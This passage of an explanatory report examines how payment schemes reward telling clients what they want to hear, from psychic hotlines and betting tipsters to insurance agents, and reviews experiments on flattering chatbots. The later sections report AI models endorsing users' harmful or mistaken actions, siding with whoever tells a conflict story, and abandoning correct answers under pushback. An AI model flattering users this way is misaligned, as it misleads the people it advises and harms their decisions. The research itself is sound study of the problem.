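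Some users seem to have tipped out of gratitude. After Google announced in November 2006 that the site would close, users no longer had a reputation to protect, but repeat users still tipped for 44% of the 68 answers they received promptly in the final weeks. A researcher hoping for such tips would have reason to make users grateful, and a welcome answer might do that as well as a thorough one. Regner's data do not show whether the answers contained good or bad news.

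### When the customer can withhold payment

West describes giving a user an unwelcome answer. He wanted the exact source of a quotation commonly attributed to a particular author. She searched extensively and reported that she could not verify who had said it. He replied that "attributed" meant the author had said it, and that he wanted to know when. He then asked a public mailing list whether the answer had been worth his $4, and he gave it one star.

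This case resembles the first form of sycophancy, agreement with a false or unfounded belief, because West could have pleased the user by agreeing with his belief. She did not, and her rating suffered. This is one person's account of one disappointed customer, and West earned only $176 from the site over four to six weeks, so she had little income to lose by disagreeing. A researcher who depended on the income might have behaved differently.

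West thought that the refund rule mainly discouraged researchers from attempting difficult questions. If users can refuse to pay for "there is no answer", researchers have a reason to pick questions that have one. Pay that depends on approval can therefore reduce how often users get bad news, even if no one softens an answer. An AI service usually has to answer whatever the user asks, so it has less opportunity to avoid giving bad news by declining questions.

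West also noticed that library patrons seldom argued when she told them a question had no definite answer, whereas paying customers sometimes insulted researchers. She attributed this to the belief that the customer is always right. But people who pay may also care more about the answer or expect more from it, and she could not separate these explanations.

Mahalo tied pay more closely to approval. The user offered at least $1, and anyone could reply. During the first few days, the user could award the money to the best answer or declare that no answer deserved it and take a full refund. If the user did neither, other members could vote. Only the winner earned anything, so an answerer who could guess what the user hoped to hear had a reason to say it. A fixed fee would not have depended on whether the user liked the answer.

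Hsieh and colleagues found that the winning answer was more likely to receive a good rating if the question asked for opinions, and less likely if the question was difficult. They did not test for flattery. Users may have rewarded opinions that matched their own, or opinion questions may just be easier to answer acceptably. They also warn that users may give high ratings to build rapport with people whose help they will want again, so a good rating is not always a judgement of the answer.

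Users who choose the best answer to their own question also respond to tone. UConn Today's *Please, Thank You, and the Impact of Online Politeness* describes a study by Lee, Rui and Whinston of Stack Exchange, a group of free question-and-answer sites. Askers were more receptive to polite answers, regardless of the quality of the information, and other readers showed the same preference less strongly. If a site let askers decide who receives a fee, the decision would therefore be made by the people most swayed by politeness.

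A polite answerer could still have told the quotation-hunter that nothing confirmed his source, so politeness alone is not sycophancy. But Lee attributes the preference for politeness to people's wish to protect their self-image, which bad news about a cherished plan threatens more than a brusque tone does. If this explanation is right, users would probably also favour praise and agreement. The study did not test that, and no one in it paid for answers.

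JustAnswer, a site where customers ask questions of professionals such as doctors and lawyers, at one time credited its experts only after the customer accepted the answer or rated it positively. An expert who gave bad news therefore risked not being paid, whereas a Google Answers researcher kept the fee unless the user requested a refund. JustAnswer would therefore be a better place than Google Answers to look for softened advice, but no published study appears to compare its experts' answers before and after a change in the rule.

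### Experts paid by an audience

Fenda, which started in China in 2016, let experts set their own prices. A user paid a chosen expert, who replied with a one-minute voice message. The expert lost the fee only by failing to reply within 48 hours, so the fee did not depend on the user's opinion of the answer. Jan and colleagues collected 212,082 answers from the app's first months. Health advice earned experts the most, followed by career advice.

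Fenda also sold each answer to other users for about 14 cents, which the expert and the asker split equally. Experts charged $2.90 on average and drew 27 listeners per answer, so listeners supplied about two-fifths of their income before the app's 10% commission. One celebrity businessman charged $500 per answer and earned another $664 from listeners.

An audience might make an expert more candid. The woman may hope to hear that she should resign, but strangers who pay to listen have no stake in her plan, and some may want a realistic account of starting a business. However, they pay before they hear the answer, so they have to decide based on the question and the expert's name. An expert who wants a larger audience may gain more by being entertaining than by being right. Jan and colleagues did not assess the quality of the answers, so their data cannot show whether an audience makes experts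 more candid.

Whale, a similar American app that used video, adds little evidence about prices because most of its answers were free. On both apps, experts who charged more did not reply faster.

Paying for popularity led some users to fake it. An earlier version of the study, *Towards Monetary Incentives in Social Q&A Services* (2017), identified 111 people on Fenda who had each asked more than 100 questions. They made up 0.13% of askers but asked 11% of the questions, and they mostly chose cheap experts with large audiences to collect the listeners' fees. Another user asked 309 of the 435 questions that one person answered, paying 16 cents each. The two were probably working together to make the answerer look popular. The answerer earned $690, and the partner earned $244 from listeners, who could not tell that most of the demand came from one account.

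## Fortune-tellers, betting tipsters and financial advisers

A Google Answers researcher usually earned the same fee whether or not the client liked the answer. Fortune-telling, betting tips and financial advice are older trades in which the seller's income depends more on what they tell the client. Sellers in each trade charge in several ways, and each way rewards different behavior.

| Seller | What triggers the pay | What the seller gains from |
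|---|---|---|
| Telephone psychic | Each minute of a call | Longer calls |
| Fortune-teller in a café | Each session | Short sessions and return visits |
| Tipster who sells tips | A subscription | Renewals |
| Tipster who refers customers to a bookmaker | A share of the customers' losses | More betting and worse bets |
| Financial adviser on commission | Each product sold | Closing the sale, especially of products with high commissions |

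### Charging by the minute

In February 2002, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, sued two Florida companies that ran a psychic hotline. Their television advertisements showed a tarot reader called Miss Cleo answering callers' questions about love, money or work and then ending the call, usually in less than three or four minutes. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2002), real callers reached contract workers around the country. The first few minutes were free. After that, the companies typically charged $4.99 a minute, and they usually cut off calls at an hour, by which time the bill could reach $300.

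The companies also paid their readers by the minute and tracked the average length of each reader's calls, known as the "call average". Their routing system sent new calls first to the readers with the highest averages. Readers with lower averages got fewer calls and sometimes a lower rate of pay, and those who fell below a minimum, often 12 or 15 minutes, could lose the work.

According to the FTC, readers used up the free minutes by asking for names and addresses and slowly reading them back. They then drew out the reading, gave vague answers and avoided ending the call. Some also misled callers about the cost, for example by telling them their free minutes had not run out.

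The companies settled in November 2002, agreeing to pay $5 million, forgive an estimated $500 million in charges and leave the pay-per-call business, the FTC announced. The average charge for a supposedly free call was $60, according to the Los Angeles Times (2002). At $4.99 a minute, that is 12 paid minutes, or 15 with three free ones, which is about the call length the companies demanded of their readers.

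The case settled, so no trial tested the allegations. The charges concerned advertising, billing and debt collection, and none of the stalling techniques in the complaint involved good news. A vague answer prolongs a call because the caller is still waiting for a clear one. The woman with the catering plan might thank the reader and hang up if she heard "yes, resign" in the third minute, but if she heard that the cards showed an obstacle, she would probably ask what it was. Per-minute pay therefore rewards unfinished answers, and a pleasing answer may even earn less, as with the emotional-support chatbot in Pahuja and colleagues' model.

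The companies used a similar approach to win repeat business. They paid readers a bonus for each new address, then wrote to past callers that a psychic had important and urgent information about their romance, finances or career. These messages gave people a reason to call again without praising them or agreeing with them.

Per-token pricing is the closest AI equivalent, since it also charges for quantity. But the hotline's average call length may be the more useful comparison. Sending calls to the readers with the longest averages would favour those who stalled for any reason, so the companies didn't have to teach every reader to stall. Training an AI model to produce long conversations could also favour stalling without anyone intending it.

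### What fortune-tellers' clients want

Other fortune-tellers charge a fixed price. At an Istanbul café described in Bianet's *Seeking guidance in uncertain times*, a reading costs about 400 liras and takes 10 to 20 minutes, so the shortest readings earn twice as much per minute as the longest. As with per-query pricing, the seller has a reason to finish quickly and to make sure the client comes back.

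A fortune-teller at the café told Bianet that clients under thirty mostly ask about love, while older ones are more concerned with money and work. In the *New Statesman*, the journalist Sarah Manavis describes a 20-year-old student who was having relationship problems and questioning her path in life. The student paid £25 for a 25-minute reading after friends told her that similar help had worked for them. These are anecdotes, but they describe people who wanted direction at an uncertain time. There is no sign that they were looking for praise, though people who want direction may still hope for a particular answer.

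Clients also reveal their hopes as the session goes on. Robin Wooffitt, who has studied conversations between psychics and their clients, notes that clients accept or reject claims in their replies. A psychic can then drop a claim the client resists and build on one she welcomes. Her reaction tests the accuracy of claims about her past, since she knows what happened, but her reaction to claims about her future shows only what she believes or wants. A fortune-teller or a chatbot could use this feedback under any form of pricing.

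Favourable predictions can also make their source seem more accurate. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) asked 238 people to fill in questionnaires about astrology and personality and to play a simulated investment game. The participants then received predictions about their future investing, supposedly from an AI system, astrology and personality psychology. The researchers had made up all the predictions, and they randomly assigned half of the participants to receive favourable ones and the rest unfavourable ones.

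Participants rated unfavourable predictions 1.19 points less valid than favourable ones on a seven-point scale, and the gap was about the same for all three sources. The researchers' estimates imply that a woman with a bachelor's degree would rate a favourable AI prediction 5.1 and an unfavourable one 3.9, just below the neutral point. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee, 2024), a thesis that draws on the same 238 participants, reports that favourable predictions also seemed more personalised, reliable and useful.

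People who believed one of the three sources tended to believe the others. With other traits held constant, ratings of the AI predictions were 0.31 points higher for each extra point people gave the astrological predictions, and 0.46 points higher for each extra point they gave the personality predictions. Lee and colleagues conclude that trust in AI has something in common with superstition. But the same people rated all three sources, and the correlation could also arise because some people rate everything generously.

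A separate questionnaire about paranormal beliefs provides somewhat better evidence. Participants scored from 15 to 95, and each extra point went with a rise of 0.02 points in the perceived validity of the AI predictions, or 1.6 points across the whole range. People who thought more analytically were not clearly more or less likely to believe the predictions.

The experiment is two years old, and people have since had far more experience with AI advice. It also does not show why good news seemed more valid. Participants may have enjoyed it, or it may have matched an existing belief that they were good investors. Gentzkow and Shapiro's theory predicts that even people who want only the truth will find a prediction more valid when it agrees with what they already believe.

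In either case, a service whose pay depended on users' ratings would earn more by predicting success. A service with a fixed charge per question would earn more only if users who gave higher ratings also came back to ask more questions. The experiment didn't test this, because nobody in it paid for a prediction or could buy another. Some people do act on such predictions. Lee cites a survey of more than 2,000 people in the United States in which about a third of Millennials and a quarter of Generation Z had made a financial decision based on their horoscope.

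### Tipsters who profit from losing bets

Betting tipsters recommend bets, usually on sport. Some charge a subscription, and many also earn money from bookmakers as "affiliates", who are paid for referring customers. Hing, Rockloff and colleagues (2024) studied this business in Australia in *Direct and affiliate wagering marketing and gambling-related harm*. Under the most common contract, the affiliate receives 25% to 40% of everything a referred customer ever loses. Other contracts pay a fixed amount when the customer registers or makes a first deposit.

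In an example from the Irish Times' *How online tipsters make a profit when punters lose*, a tipster with a 30% deal earns €30 when a referred customer loses €100. The share covers all losses on the account, even from bets the tipster never recommended, according to the BBC's *The social media tipsters who win when you lose* (2016). When a customer wins, the bookmaker deducts money from the tipster's balance. Some bookmakers reset a negative balance to zero at the end of the month, while others make the tipster earn it back before paying them again.

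The two incomes create conflicting incentives. Suppose a tipster charges a subscriber €20 a month and also receives 30% of her betting losses. Winning tips help keep her subscribed, but once she loses more than €67 a month, the tipster earns more from her losses than from her subscription. An employee of a large tipping company told The Irish Times that it could make €70,000 to €90,000 a month from customers' losses. At 30%, those customers would be losing €233,000 to €300,000 a month.

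This doesn't mean that tipsters pick losers on purpose. One tipster told The Irish Times that a certain loser is as hard to find as a certain winner. Recommending a type of bet that favours the bookmaker is easier. An accumulator combines several predictions and pays only if all of them are correct, so the bookmaker's advantage compounds. If the bookmaker keeps an average of 5% of the stake for each prediction, the customer's average loss on a €10 bet is 50 cents for a single prediction and €2.26 for a five-part accumulator. The tipster's 30% share rises from 15 cents to 68 cents.

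The company's employee said that accumulators nearly always lose but are the most popular bets, because they promise the largest winnings. The Irish Times found a firm with almost 600,000 Twitter followers promoting an accumulator at odds of 103 to 1, on a page with 17 advertisements for bookmakers. The tipster here profits by giving followers the hopeful tip they want, even if a candid tipster would tell them to avoid it. However, this evidence covers only the kind of bet, and doesn't show whether tipsters also agree with their followers' opinions, for instance by backing the team their followers support.

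A more serious accusation is that some tipsters deliberately lose the last bet in challenges where followers keep reinvesting their winnings. Charlie, a 19-year-old tipster, told the BBC that he had seen others do this after building £25 up towards £1,000, to collect more from followers' losses. This would usually pay less than it seems to. A follower who turns £25 into £500 and then loses it all is only £25 down, so the tipster's 30% comes to £7.50. The tipster would earn £150 only if the bookmaker had cleared the tipster's negative balance before the last bet.

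Charlie has a 30% deal himself, but said he earned enough from sign-up fees and cared too much about his image to disappoint his followers. Reputation may restrain tipsters more than fortune-tellers, because followers know the result of a match within hours.

Joseph Buchdahl, a betting analyst who has worked as an affiliate since the early 2000s, questions whether the arrangement harms anyone. He told The Irish Times that if a customer is going to lose €100 anyway, it makes no difference whether the bookmaker keeps all of it or passes €30 to the affiliate. His argument holds only if the affiliate doesn't change how much the customer bets.

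An experiment by Hing and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that. They asked 99 regular bettors to opt out of bookmakers' direct messages for two weeks and compared them with 150 others who had also been willing to opt out but kept receiving the messages. Those who opted out placed 23% fewer bets, spent 39% less and reported 67% fewer harms. The experiment did not test tips, but it shows that betting promotions can increase losses.

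Customers often don't know about the conflict of interest. Hing and colleagues surveyed 1,015 people who bet online at least once a fortnight and found that 38% used free betting information services and 11% used paid tipsters. The researchers also examined ten affiliates' websites, and the ties to bookmakers were not obvious on most of them. Buchdahl, who discloses on his own site that he earns money from customers' losses, thinks the law should require affiliates to do the same.

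### Checking a tipster's record

A tipster with a profitable record might be worth paying despite the conflict of interest. Buchdahl says that almost nobody has the skill to beat bookmakers in the long run, but tipsters' advertisements often suggest otherwise. To address this, the Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP), which writes the UK's advertising code, requires tipsters who claim past winners or profits to have registered each tip with an independent body before the race.

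In its advice on the rule, last updated in 2016, CAP also explains why genuine profits may not be enough. Isiris Racing Services advertised a profit of more than £2,800 "in just a couple of weeks" and could show that it had made the money, but the regulator found that it had picked a favourable period. In other cases, customers could not get the odds the tipster had quoted. The advice cites five rulings on Isiris between 2012 and 2015, which suggests adverse rulings alone were a weak deterrent.

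Registration prevents tipsters from inventing winners or leaving out losers, but a genuine record can still be the result of luck, as it was for the coin-toss predictions people bought in Powdthavee and Riyanto's experiment. A tipster who guesses at random on even-odds bets has a 17% chance of getting at least seven out of ten right, but only about a one in 25,000 chance of getting at least 70 out of 100 right, so a registered record is informative only if it is long.

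The UK's broadcasting code, published by the ASA, the country's advertising regulator, also bans money-back guarantees in advertisements for tipsters. A tipster could profit from such a guarantee without any knowledge, even though it seems to reward accuracy. Suppose 1,000 people pay £20 each for a tip on a tennis match, and the tipster tells half of them to back one player and half to back the other. The tipster then refunds the 500 who lost, which costs nothing beyond their fees, and keeps £10,000 from the rest.

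The same method could check an AI system's forecasts, but it would work poorly for career advice, because the AI company would probably have replaced the model before the results were known.

### Which mistakes financial advisers correct

Financial advice contains more real information than a tarot reading, but it is also hard to judge because retirement savings take decades to show results. For *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012), Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar sent trained visitors, posing as ordinary clients, to ask American advisers for help with their investments. Some of the visitors' portfolios contained mistakes that were profitable for the adviser, and others contained mistakes that the adviser could earn money by correcting.

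*Demand-side and Supply-side Constraints in the Market for Financial Advice* (Reuter and Schoar, 2024), a review of later research, describes the portfolios in more detail.

| Visitor's investments | What would help the client | What would pay the adviser | What advisers tended to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only shares in the client's employer | Spreading the risk | Selling the client new funds | Correct the mistake |
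| Funds chosen for recent high returns | Giving up this strategy | Frequent switching between funds | Encourage the mistake |
| A diversified set of cheap index funds | Staying put | Moving to funds with higher fees | Argue for the move |

A comparison group held certificates of deposit, had no clear strategy and said they would take more risk for a higher return.

The advisers' behaviour matched their financial interest in all three cases. They agreed with clients who were chasing returns, which looks like sycophancy, but they contradicted clients with index funds, who were already doing the right thing. If the study had included only the clients chasing returns, it would have seemed to show that advisers tell clients what they want to hear.

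Unequal mark-ups create this incentive in the credence-goods model. It concerns which product the adviser sells, and the study's advisers had no similar reason to praise a client's career plans.

Schoar said in a statement about the study that honest advisers can struggle to compete for clients who know little about finance, because less scrupulous rivals can attract those clients with exaggerated claims.

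### Agreeing with the client to close a sale

Commission can also reward agreement directly, because an adviser earns nothing from a client who doesn't buy. The clearest evidence comes from India, where Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2013), in *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, sent trained visitors to ask life insurance agents about term and whole life insurance. Term insurance pays out only if the customer dies within a fixed period, while whole life insurance is also a form of saving and costs much more.

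Term insurance was the better choice for most people. Combined with a savings account, it could provide more than six times the value of a whole life policy. But agents earned far more from whole life policies. In 60 pilot visits by people who needed term insurance, agents recommended it only 9% of the time.

Anagol and colleagues then varied the visitors' needs and beliefs separately. Term insurance suited some visitors' needs, while others had trouble saving, so whole life insurance could make sense for them. Within each group, some said they preferred term insurance and others whole life. The agents responded to the visitors' mistaken beliefs as much as to their actual needs, even when the more suitable product paid a higher commission.

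Agents may go along with a client's wrong beliefs because their expected income is the commission times the chance of a sale. Suppose the suitable product pays the agent $100 and the one the client asks for pays $60. If the client buys 80% of the time when the agent agrees with her and 40% of the time when the agent contradicts her, the agent earns an average of $48 by agreeing and $40 by correcting her. In the 2017 published version of their study, Anagol and colleagues again report that agents went along with wrong beliefs.

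Of the evidence from these trades, this study comes closest to sycophancy in which an adviser agrees with a false belief. It also shows that pay encourages such agreement when the client decides, after hearing the advice, whether the adviser gets paid. An AI service that earns money only when the user accepts its answer is in the same position as the agents, unlike one that charges per question.

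Competition improved the agents' advice. They were more likely to make a suitable recommendation when visitors mentioned having already spoken to another agent. Competition has no such effect in Mullainathan and Shleifer's theory, where readers enjoy having their beliefs confirmed, but few people are attached to a belief about life insurance. The woman with the catering plan has much more invested in her belief, so she might be less welcoming of a rival's candid answer.

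Disclosure worked less well. In July 2010, India's insurance regulator began to require agents to disclose their commissions on a type of policy linked to the stock market. Anagol and colleagues found that agents then became much less likely to recommend it, and instead recommended whole life policies, which paid higher commissions that they did not have to disclose. An AI company that had to disclose one source of income might similarly shift to another.

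Banning commissions has drawbacks too. Reuter and Schoar discuss a model in which advisers on a flat wage have no reason to look for clients, so a ban would leave some people without advice. Prendergast found a similar trade-off for yes-men.

Some advisers who agree with a client's mistake may sincerely share it. Reuter and Schoar describe a study of Canadian advisers whose own investments had the same flaws as their clients' and performed just as badly, even after the advisers had left the industry. In a survey of 32 Indian insurance agents, many also seemed to hold mistaken views about the two products. An adviser who repeats a false belief in good faith isn't being sycophantic, and changing how such advisers charge would do little to improve their advice. An AI model that has learned a common mistake from its training data presents the same problem.

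### How AI advice differs from these trades

A coin-toss prediction or a tarot reading contains no useful information about the future, so the seller offers only the experience. An AI system can calculate that the woman's savings will last five months, and she can check the arithmetic. Unlike psychics, AI companies therefore have a reason to make their systems accurate, at least for answers users can verify.

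Good answers on easy subjects can earn trust that carries over to harder ones. Reuter and Schoar describe an Australian experiment in which clients were more likely to follow an adviser's biased advice later if the adviser had given good advice on an easy topic at the first meeting. Someone who has relied on a chatbot for recipes and spreadsheets may likewise give too much weight to its opinion of her business.

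AI companies also rarely profit when a user's plan fails. If the catering business collapses, the AI company gains nothing from the $20,000 she loses, and it may lose a subscriber who can no longer afford the monthly fee. Its interests are less opposed to hers than a tipster's would be, but they are only weakly aligned, because it would receive the same subscription if she followed candid advice and kept her job. Its income would be more like commission if it came from advertisers or from referring users to lenders and suppliers.

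Human advisers may tailor their advice less than AI systems do. Reuter and Schoar describe a study of more than 10,000 Canadian advisers, in which the adviser's identity explained much more of the variation in clients' portfolios than the clients' own characteristics did. Each adviser gave nearly everyone similar recommendations. A chatbot can adjust each answer to the user's stated hopes at almost no cost, so it could agree with users more consistently than a busy adviser does, even if its seller had a weaker financial incentive to do so.

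Whether biased advice harms someone also depends on what she would have done without it. Reuter and Schoar discuss evidence from a retirement plan for university employees in Oregon, where those who used brokers took more investment risk than similar employees without them, many of whom left their money in the plan's default, a safe fund with low returns. The brokers' recommendations were expensive but may still have been better than that default. However, a simple fund that adjusts its investments to the saver's age earned more after fees than the brokers' clients did, for a similar level of risk. A slightly flattering chatbot could likewise help someone who would otherwise have asked nobody, and still leave her worse off than if she had spent an hour with an accountant.

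## Experiments on whether people prefer flattering AI

Several research teams have tested whether users prefer flattering chatbots by having people talk to chatbots that differed in how readily they agreed. In some experiments people preferred the more flattering chatbot, and in others they liked it no better than an ordinary one, or slightly less. Participants did not pay for answers, so the experiments measure demand for flattery but provide little evidence about the effect of price.

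### How often AI models side with the user

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how often 11 AI models approved of what users had done or planned to do. Their 2025 preprint of the same title lists the models, which included GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The team tested them between March and August 2025, so all of them are now old.

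The team used three sets of prompts. The first contained 3,027 requests for advice. The second contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. The team chose only posts where readers had decided that the writer had behaved badly. The third contained 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

The paper's headline result is that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The paper doesn't specify whether this is a relative increase or a gap in percentage points, but only a gap in percentage points fits its other figures. On the advice requests, human advisers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models averaged 48 points higher, at about 87%. A relative increase of 48% would have taken them only to 58%. On the Reddit posts, the models sided with the writer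 in 51% of cases. These posts were selected so that the human rate was zero, so a relative increase can't be calculated. The models also endorsed 47% of the harmful acts. The average of 48, 51 and 47 rounds to 49.

Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* repeated the advice result as "48 percent more", which most readers would probably take as a relative increase, smaller than one of 48 percentage points.

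The 87% covers only replies that clearly approved or disapproved, which were 885 of the 3,027 for the typical model. The preprint reports that models also endorsed users more than humans did under other ways of counting. The Reddit result is harder to interpret because the models had to choose between two verdicts on posts where the writer was always in the wrong, so a model guessing at random would have scored 50%.

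A better test is to describe the same conflict from both sides. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, did this for 1,591 conflicts with GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model. In 25% of them, the model told each side that they were not at fault, which suggests that it sided with whoever was telling the story.

### A flattering chatbot against a critical one

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants read one of four dilemmas from the Reddit forum and imagined being the writer. They then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised the writer's actions. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with GPT-4o over eight turns. One version of the chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other had instructions to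 treat them as the opposite.

The table gives the estimated effect of the flattering version compared with the critical one, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Participants' rating | Dilemma, tone also varied | Dilemma, source also varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| How right they were | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
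| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning with similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Flattery clearly affected people's views of their own conflicts, though less than their views of imagined ones. In the live chat, the flattering version raised participants' stated likelihood of returning by 13% and their trust in the chatbot by 8% to 9%. In the dilemma experiments, participants also wrote to the other person in the story. Three-quarters of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with half of those who had read a flattering one.

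Neither a warmer tone nor labelling the reply as written by a human or an AI made a significant difference to how people judged the conflict. People trusted the supposed human more and were more willing to return to them, but flattery swayed people equally under either label. General distrust of AI therefore seems to offer little protection against flattery.

According to the preprint, participants called the flattering and critical chatbots objective or fair about equally often. If they took the flattering chatbot's agreement as a sign of good judgement, they rewarded flattery without wanting it for its own sake, as in Gentzkow and Shapiro's theory.

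These results don't show that a company would gain return visits by making an ordinary chatbot more flattering, because the comparison chatbot was unusually harsh. It was instructed to condemn the user whatever the facts, so it wasn't a candid adviser either. Cheng and colleagues didn't test a neutral version, and they report that people often read neutral replies as approval. They also had no group that received no advice, so the critical chatbot may have caused part of the difference in people's conviction by making them doubt themselves.

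### A choice of three assistants

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) added a neutral assistant in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. They asked 500 American adults to describe a personal situation, discuss it briefly with three unlabelled assistants, and pick the one they would most like to keep talking to. One assistant supported the user's views, one offered several perspectives without taking a side, and one questioned the user's reasoning. All three had the same instructions on tone.

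People chose the flattering assistant 54.6% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say it understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging assistant to say it was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to mention objective advice.

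In a separate experiment with 391 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that users rated the flattering assistant higher than the neutral one for emotional support and for recognising their strengths. Ratings for practical advice and new perspectives did not differ significantly. These users therefore seem to have valued comfort, which is closer to Mullainathan and Shleifer's theory, in which readers enjoy having their beliefs confirmed.

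The neutral assistant was also less affirming than a typical chatbot. Ordinary models lean toward agreement, so Ibrahim and colleagues used a second AI step to remove any validating language from its replies. Even so, 45.4% of participants preferred one of the less agreeable assistants to the flattering one.

Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations about personal matters, mostly ones where they were considering something unwise. People with the flattering assistant felt more understood by it, and this feeling grew over time. Their preference for asking friends and family over the AI was 0.37 points weaker than the neutral group's on a seven-point scale. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions, at 5.51 against 5.70.

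Of these findings, the three-week results are the best evidence that flattery could build a lasting habit, which would be valuable to a company that sells subscriptions. But people with the flattering assistant were not significantly more likely to stay in the study than people with the other two assistants. About 84% of those with an assistant completed all 12 conversations. A $10 bonus for finishing may have hidden a difference.

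Flattery could even reduce sales for a company that charges per question. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 592 people discussed a problem with either the flattering or the neutral assistant. Those who got the flattering assistant felt more strongly that they had talked about the problem enough.

### More flattery than usual

Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,510 American participants each make ten decisions drawn from a set of 30, such as how much money to share with a stranger, how much to invest in a fund, and how much tax someone owes. Before each decision, participants reported which way they were leaning. They then either decided without help, talked to a chatbot designed to resemble ChatGPT, or talked to a more flattering version instructed to make them feel confident about their leaning.

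Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the more flattering version.

Without a chatbot, people who leaned in opposite directions made choices about 1.03 standard deviations apart (a standard deviation measures how much choices normally vary). The ordinary chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth, and made answers more accurate on problems that had a correct solution. With the more flattering version, the gap was about the same as with no chatbot.

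When Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers, 82% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would drive people apart. Users' habit of discounting flattery they expect may explain why the experiment found otherwise.

After each decision, participants rated the conversation and chose whether to use the same chatbot or a different one for a later decision. The more flattering version did slightly worse on all three measures. On five-point scales, participants rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, from an average of 65%, although this last difference could be due to chance.

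These effects are tiny, but they give no sign that participants wanted more flattery. Participants cared more about which model they had talked to. Half of the conversations used GPT-4o and half used the newer GPT-5.2, and people were about 5 percentage points more likely to choose GPT-5.2 again.

Naveed and Fain covered a wider range in one study. They instructed GPT-5.4 mini to be objective, mildly flattering or strongly flattering, and compared these versions with the ordinary model. The instructions for the objective version were to judge claims on their merits and remain respectful. In one experiment, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. In another, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written.

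In the policy discussions, people were least satisfied with the objective version. On a five-point scale, they rated the ordinary model 0.64 points higher, the mildly flattering version 0.47 points higher and the strongly flattering version 0.52 points higher. They also found the objective version less respectful than the other three, despite its instructions. The ordinary model and the two flattering versions did not differ significantly. But each group had only about 50 people, so the experiment could have missed a small preference for extra flattery.

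Naveed and Fain also tested how well each version held on to correct answers when a simulated user kept disputing them. At the end, the objective version was right 82% of the time, the ordinary model 60% and the strongly flattering version 9%. The strongly flattering version gave way to almost every challenge, but people rated it no higher than the ordinary model. However, they rated the chatbots on policy questions, which had no correct answers, so they had little chance to notice this weakness.

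Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked the objective version because it disagreed or because of how it expressed that disagreement. If the problem was tone, a company could make a candid chatbot popular by making it more courteous. MIT researchers plan to separate the two explanations by varying how far a chatbot distorts the facts and how flattering its wording is, according to LaMontagne in *AI Sycophancy*.

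### Why the experiments disagree

Most of the conflict disappears once the comparisons are set side by side.

| Experiment | Comparison for the flattering AI | Subject | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | A version that condemned the user | Personal conflicts | For the flattering AI |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Neutral and challenging versions | Users' own situations | For the flattering AI, by 54.6% |
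| Naveed and Fain | An objective version | Policy questions | For the flattering AI |
| Naveed and Fain | The ordinary model | Policy questions | No clear preference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | An ordinary chatbot | Mostly economic decisions | Slightly against the flattering AI |

People preferred flattering AI to chatbots less affirming than the ones they normally use, but not to ordinary chatbots. The simplest explanation is that users like some validation, but no more than current models already give. Naveed and Fain found both results with the same people and questions, so differences in topic can't fully explain the pattern.

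The choice of comparison chatbot may also affect how much harm flattery appears to cause. In a further experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that a single conversation with a flattering assistant, compared with a neutral one, did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more or make them less willing to consider that person's perspective. Cheng and colleagues used different measures, but the result supports the suspicion that their critical chatbot produced part of the effect they found.

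The topic probably matters too. People have little personal stake in an estimate of someone else's tax bill, whereas participants in Cheng and colleagues' live chat were having their own conduct judged. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery may have stronger effects on decisions closer to a person's identity. None of these four studies compared an ordinary chatbot with a more flattering one on personal matters, though that comparison would best predict how the woman with the catering plan would react.

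Users disagree about flattery. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, analysed 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from Reddit's ChatGPT forum. Constant praise irritated some users so much that they wanted to scream, and some checked ChatGPT's answers against rival chatbots. Others, especially people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation, sought affirmation. People who post about flattery are not typical users, but their disagreement suggests that an average over 30 economic decisions could hide a group who want more flattery.

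The measures of demand also differed. Cheng and colleagues asked whether people would return with similar questions, and Ibrahim and colleagues asked which conversation people wanted to continue. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who had already made one decision chose a chatbot for a different one. Someone might enjoy reassurance about a quarrel with her sister but still want a more critical adviser for her next investment.

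### Flattery in the models on sale

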